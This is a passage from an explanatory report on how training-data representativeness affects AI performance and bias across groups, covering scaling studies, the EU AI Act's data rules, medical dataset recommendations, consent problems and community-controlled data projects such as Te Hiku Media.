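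The researchers also compared training a new model on one language alone with continuing to train an existing multilingual model on that language. The multilingual model did better in training runs of up to about 144 billion tokens. The new model overtook it between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Most languages with little text online could not supply that much without heavy repetition, so starting from a multilingual model is usually better for them.

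### Averages that hide groups

Researchers usually summarise results like these with scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's overall performance improves with more data, parameters or computing. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that these laws can hide losses for some communities. They extend the curse of multilinguality, in which languages compete for a model's capacity, to communities. The needs of different communities may also compete for capacity, and the communities with the least data may lose most.

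Average error can fall even as one group's error rises. Suppose 95% of test cases come from one group, whose error falls from 20% to 15%, and 5% come from another, whose error rises from 40% to 50%. Overall error falls from 21% to about 17%, and a scaling law fitted to overall error would show steady progress.

The studies of images and languages support part of the argument. ImageNet scores favoured English-only data, which made models worse at recognising landmarks elsewhere. But there is little evidence that adding data from the same sources lowered accuracy for particular groups. The largest Google model became more accurate on photographs from Africa and from poor homes, and an ImageNet score alone would have hidden gains in Bengali and Swahili. In the smallest model, accuracy on African photographs fell from 89.4% to 88.8%, but accuracy on European ones fell slightly more. Longpre and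 colleagues measured mild competition between languages, which came from adding languages to a model without enlarging it.

Diaz and Madaio also object that a benchmark applies one definition of a good answer to everybody, although communities may disagree about what is good. These tests cannot settle that objection. Two groups might rate the same summary of a political dispute very differently, and a single accuracy score could not capture that. As a system reaches more people, it is likely to encounter more such disagreements. Separate scores for each group would not be enough, because the groups might need different measures.

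### Stereotyped associations

Accuracy scores also don't measure the associations a model learns between groups and other things, such as jobs. If 80% of the web's pictures of managers show men, about 80% of the pictures in a larger sample will too, so there is no reason to expect the association to disappear as the training set grows.

Wang and colleagues had their models label randomly chosen ImageNet pictures as "male" or "female", though most of the pictures have nothing to do with either. The largest model chose "male" 86.8% of the time when trained on 1 billion images and 86.6% when trained on 100 billion. Increasing the training set from 10 billion to 100 billion images also did not reduce the model's tendency to link men and women with different occupations, such as manager and secretary.

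Other researchers have found that some associations get worse with larger training sets. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared public models trained on 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a collection taken from the web. They used portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt, and had each model choose among eight labels: "human being", four that likened the person to an animal, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often three models chose "criminal" for men with the smaller dataset and then with the larger one.

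| Model | Black men | White men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 (428 million parameters) | 12.4%, then 77.4% | 8.1%, then 61.3% | 4.3, then 16.1 points |
| ViT-B-16 (150 million) | 89.0%, then 49.5% | 62.6%, then 26.9% | 26.4, then 22.6 points |
| ViT-B-32 (151 million) | 99.5%, then 79.6% | 89.3%, then 33.3% | 10.2, then 46.2 points |

Birhane and colleagues emphasise that the label became much more common in the largest model, and note that it became less common in the smaller ones. But in ViT-B-32 it became much rarer for white men than for Black men, so the gap between them more than quadrupled.

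In the largest model, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by about as much as the share labelled "suspicious person" fell, so the model had mostly replaced one hostile label with another. The share of white women labelled "human being" fell by 56 points. The researchers acknowledge that different labels or wording could reverse some results, and that the models may have differed in other training settings. The larger dataset also included looser matches between images and captions, so quality changed along with size. The study shows that more data does not reliably protect against racist labelling, though it does not establish that more data generally makes models more racist.

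The larger dataset also had a nearly 12% higher rate of hateful text, according to the Mozilla Foundation's account of an earlier audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023). *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites another comparison in which moving to the larger dataset doubled a measure of gender skew.

Changing the mixture of training data works better than adding more of it, though only up to a point. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models, some on data in which men and women appeared equally often and gender was unrelated to occupation. Balancing the data reduced both the models' preference for "man" in unrelated pictures and the links they made between gender and occupation. With unbalanced data, more training did not reduce the preference for "man", and it strengthened the links between gender and occupation.

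Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training substantially changed the general preference for "man". The links between gender and occupations weakened gradually, in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A developer can therefore correct the general preference in a finished model with a little further training, but correcting stereotypes about occupations requires balanced data for much more of the training.

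The researchers also tried removing the association between gender and possible proxies such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the preference for "man" but made the links between gender and occupations worse than simple balancing did, probably because the method could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

Balancing tended to make models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues avoided this decline by using a newer type of model and data filtered for quality. Balancing then raised ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 77.5%, and the share of images with a correct caption among the model's top five from 86% to 87%. But quality filters can also discard images from less familiar cultures, so using one to avoid the decline may widen the gaps between countries.

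## Legal duties to use representative data, and the costs of collecting it

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires representative data for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that employers, lenders and hospitals use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and delayed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. No developer has yet had to comply, so there is no evidence of whether Article 10 reduces disparity.

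### What Article 10 requires

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page covers training data, test data, and the validation data developers use to choose a model's settings. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. It must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system is meant to be used on. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements even if no single dataset does.

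Representation is only part of the article. Developers must also manage their data in ways that could reveal other causes of disparity.

| Duty in Article 10 | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Assess whether enough suitable data is available | A group with too few records |
| State what the data is supposed to measure | Health costs standing in for illness |
| Manage labelling and cleaning properly | Outcomes recorded wrongly for one group |
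| Allow for the place and setting of use | Records from a hospital with milder cases |
| Check for bias where outputs affect later inputs | Rejected borrowers who cannot build a credit history |

The article does not define "sufficiently", and it sets no maximum gap between groups. Developers must look for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them. A hospital and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a difference of three percentage points in missed cancers between groups counts as such a bias.

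### Permission to process sensitive data

A developer can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing or guessing who belongs to each. But EU law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that these systems can also cause harmful bias, for example when an agency uses software to score applications for public permits.

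The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction* allows this only when it is "strictly necessary", and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects it, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
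- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The developer records why the processing was necessary.

These conditions protect the people in the records, but some of them make disparities harder to measure. A hospital with only 50 test patients from a small ethnic group could get a more precise estimate by pooling their records with those from other hospitals. The ban on sharing appears to prevent this, and may also prevent the hospital from giving the records to an independent auditor. If the developer updates the model after the data is deleted, checking the new version may require collecting the same sensitive data again.

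The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. The final text applies the same six conditions to everyone who relies on the exception. For systems that are not high-risk, it allows a search for bias but does not require one.

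### Recommendations for medical data

Medicine has more detailed guidance, though it is voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) contains 29 recommendations from the STANDING Together project. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, doctors, computer scientists and regulators. In the first of several voting rounds, 194 people commented on draft recommendations. A final meeting of 26 people kept those that won at least 70% of the votes.

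Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who compile datasets. They should report which groups are missing and why, whether some groups have more missing values than others, and which labels are at high risk of bias. They should also give the proportion of patients recorded as "other" or "unknown". This would have helped with the Boston intensive care data, where error was highest for patients recorded as "Other", a group the hospital couldn't recruit more people from without knowing who was in it.

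The other eleven are for people who use the data to build or test AI. Before testing, they should identify groups that may be at risk of worse performance or harm. They should then report the system's performance for each group, with a measure of uncertainty, and check for performance gaps in groups they had not identified beforehand. If a group is under-represented, they should say so, explain why and plan how to limit the consequences.

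The recommendations set no minimum number of patients and no maximum gap between groups, because Alderman and colleagues wanted to encourage reflection rather than provide a checklist. They regard an openly reported limitation as a strength of a dataset. This makes honest reporting easier, but a developer could follow every recommendation and still sell a system that works badly for one group. Buyers and regulators would have to act on what the developer reported. The voting measured agreement among the participants, not whether the recommendations reduce disparity.

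### Proportional shares, sufficient counts or measured performance

"Sufficiently representative" could mean that each group's share of the data matches its share of the population, that each group has enough records, or that a system trained on the data demonstrably works for each group. The wording of Article 10 does not settle which meaning applies. Its references to statistical properties and quantity fit the first two readings, while the duty to examine and correct bias will often require developers to measure performance.

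The experiments give little support to a legal test based on proportional shares of the data. Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, a small group should usually make up more than its proportional share. Training on equal shares of women and men did not make face recognition equally accurate for both, and in datasets of records about people, cutting a group's share often made little difference.

Testing a system on a proportional sample of patients is also expensive. Measuring an error rate of 10% in one group with a standard error of one percentage point requires 900 patients from that group. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a proportional test set would need 18,000 patients. A hospital that deliberately recruited from the group could get the same precision with far fewer patients.

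The evidence better supports having enough examples from each group, because error generally falls as a group's own sample grows, and then the benefit tails off. But no single number would be enough for every task. A few hundred high-earning women seem to have been enough for the income data, whereas about a million images from Maori web pages were not enough for Google's image-text models. Counting examples also doesn't reveal other problems, such as the thin credit files of many minority mortgage applicants.

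Measured performance is the best supported of the three, since performance is the law's ultimate concern and measuring it can reveal a disparity whatever the cause. Outsiders can measure it too, as the auditors of face analysis products did without seeing any training data. But a test is only as good as its labels, and wrong labels can do more damage than under-representation. Measuring a gap also doesn't identify its cause, so the developer still has to test whether collecting more data would help.

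A sensible regulator might therefore ask for each group's error rates on local test data, with standard errors. Where the gap between groups is large, it might also ask for evidence of how more records would affect it. Each group's share of the data and number of records would help explain a poor result, but would not excuse it.

### Consent and surveillance

Even where more data would help, someone has to collect it from people. In 2019, the New York Daily News reported that a contractor gathering face scans for Google had targeted Black homeless people in Atlanta, offering them $5 gift cards. According to the television station WTSP, the contractor wanted more data on darker skin, which face recognition software handles poorly. The city demanded an explanation, and Google suspended the programme and investigated. Google concluded that the conduct had broken its policies on voluntary studies,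 but did not say which reported practices it had confirmed.

Recruiting directly from a badly served group was reasonable, but $5 puts more pressure on someone with no money than on someone with plenty. The people scanned also had little to gain, as many may never have owned the Google devices whose security features the company mentioned in its statement.

Google said it would in future do this research only at its own sites, where it could better control how researchers treated participants. That may prevent similar abuses, but it could also exclude people who live far away or distrust the company. Taking photographs from the web avoids recruiting anyone, but the Flickr users whose pictures IBM included in Diversity in Faces had not agreed to this use. Dataset compilers who follow the STANDING Together recommendations would record what people were told and whether they consented, which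 would at least make such cases visible.

Another objection, which consent does not resolve, is that better data can improve a system that others will use against the people who supplied it. Suppose one in every 1,000 police facial recognition searches produces a wrongful match, whatever the person's group. If police run 10,000 searches for suspects from one community and 1,000 for suspects from another of the same size, they will wrongly match about ten people from the first and one from the second. Balanced training data might have equalised the error rates, but it would not change how often police search for people from each community. More accurate software also makes it easier to identify people at a protest.

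Staying out of the training data gives an individual little protection. Police can still search for that person with software trained on other people's faces, and it may make more false matches as a result. Refusing to take part protects a group only if it prevents the system from being used. Whether to allow a system is a separate question from how good its data should be. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, whereas Article 10 regulates the data of systems the law allows.

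The case for inclusion is much stronger when the service is useful. Alderman and colleagues point out that people who are poorly represented in datasets are less likely to benefit from health technologies built on those datasets. If the software misses a woman's cancer, she gains nothing from her scans having stayed private. Someone who can't type and whose dialect a speech recogniser misunderstands may lose access to a service that works for everyone else.

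### Data that communities control

Some communities want the technology but object to the terms on which companies usually collect their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, argues in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) that Indigenous people who upload their data to platforms such as Google and Facebook give up their rights to it. Google's terms, for example, let it create new works from uploaded content, which may include training models that it then sells. Te Hiku Media seeks self-determination and does not believe that inclusion in another company's system achieves it.

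The broadcaster also recognises that communities that withhold knowledge to prevent exploitation may end up keeping it from their own members, which stops them passing it on. The broadcaster had thousands of hours of archived audio, and transcribing native speakers by hand was slow, so it decided to build its own speech recognition software.

Te Hiku Media first won the support of elders, who came to the station to read phrases aloud. This was too slow, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, so Te Hiku Media opened the project to children, adults and people learning Māori as a second language. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, or about seven minutes per person. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, report that Te Hiku Media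 used this speech to build the first speech recogniser for Māori, which now speeds up the transcription of the archive.

The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors to Te Hiku Media keep ownership of their data, and that its models use only material given with full consent. Te Hiku Media's licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. According to NVIDIA, Te Hiku Media may use the data only for the benefit of Māori people. The licence directly addresses the surveillance objection, but it works only if someone notices violations and can enforce it.

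The speed of the campaign suggests that data may be scarce partly because of a lack of trust. Te Hiku Media, which had been broadcasting since 1990, attributes its success partly to the trust it had built with Māori communities. A company with no such history might not get the same response. The recordings also differ from the archive, because learners reading short phrases do not sound like elders in conversation. A fair test of the software would score learners and elders separately.

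*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes the work involved in a much smaller project, a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. A community member started the platform, and the community governs the data, although the paper does not specify a licence. So far, 77 translators have produced 12,124 English-Hula sentence pairs, and four reviewers check their work. Reviewers approved 91% of the sentences after a single translation.

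Community members in cities, who often speak less Hula but have more money, contribute to a fund that pays translators in the village 0.10 kina per sentence. At that rate, 12,124 translations would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars. The technology has cost less than $20. Neither figure includes the time of the reviewers or the person who built the platform. The collection is tiny by the standards of language models, partly because half of the English sentences have eight words or fewer. Olewale and colleagues plan to train a translation model on it next, and then to work on speech recognition.
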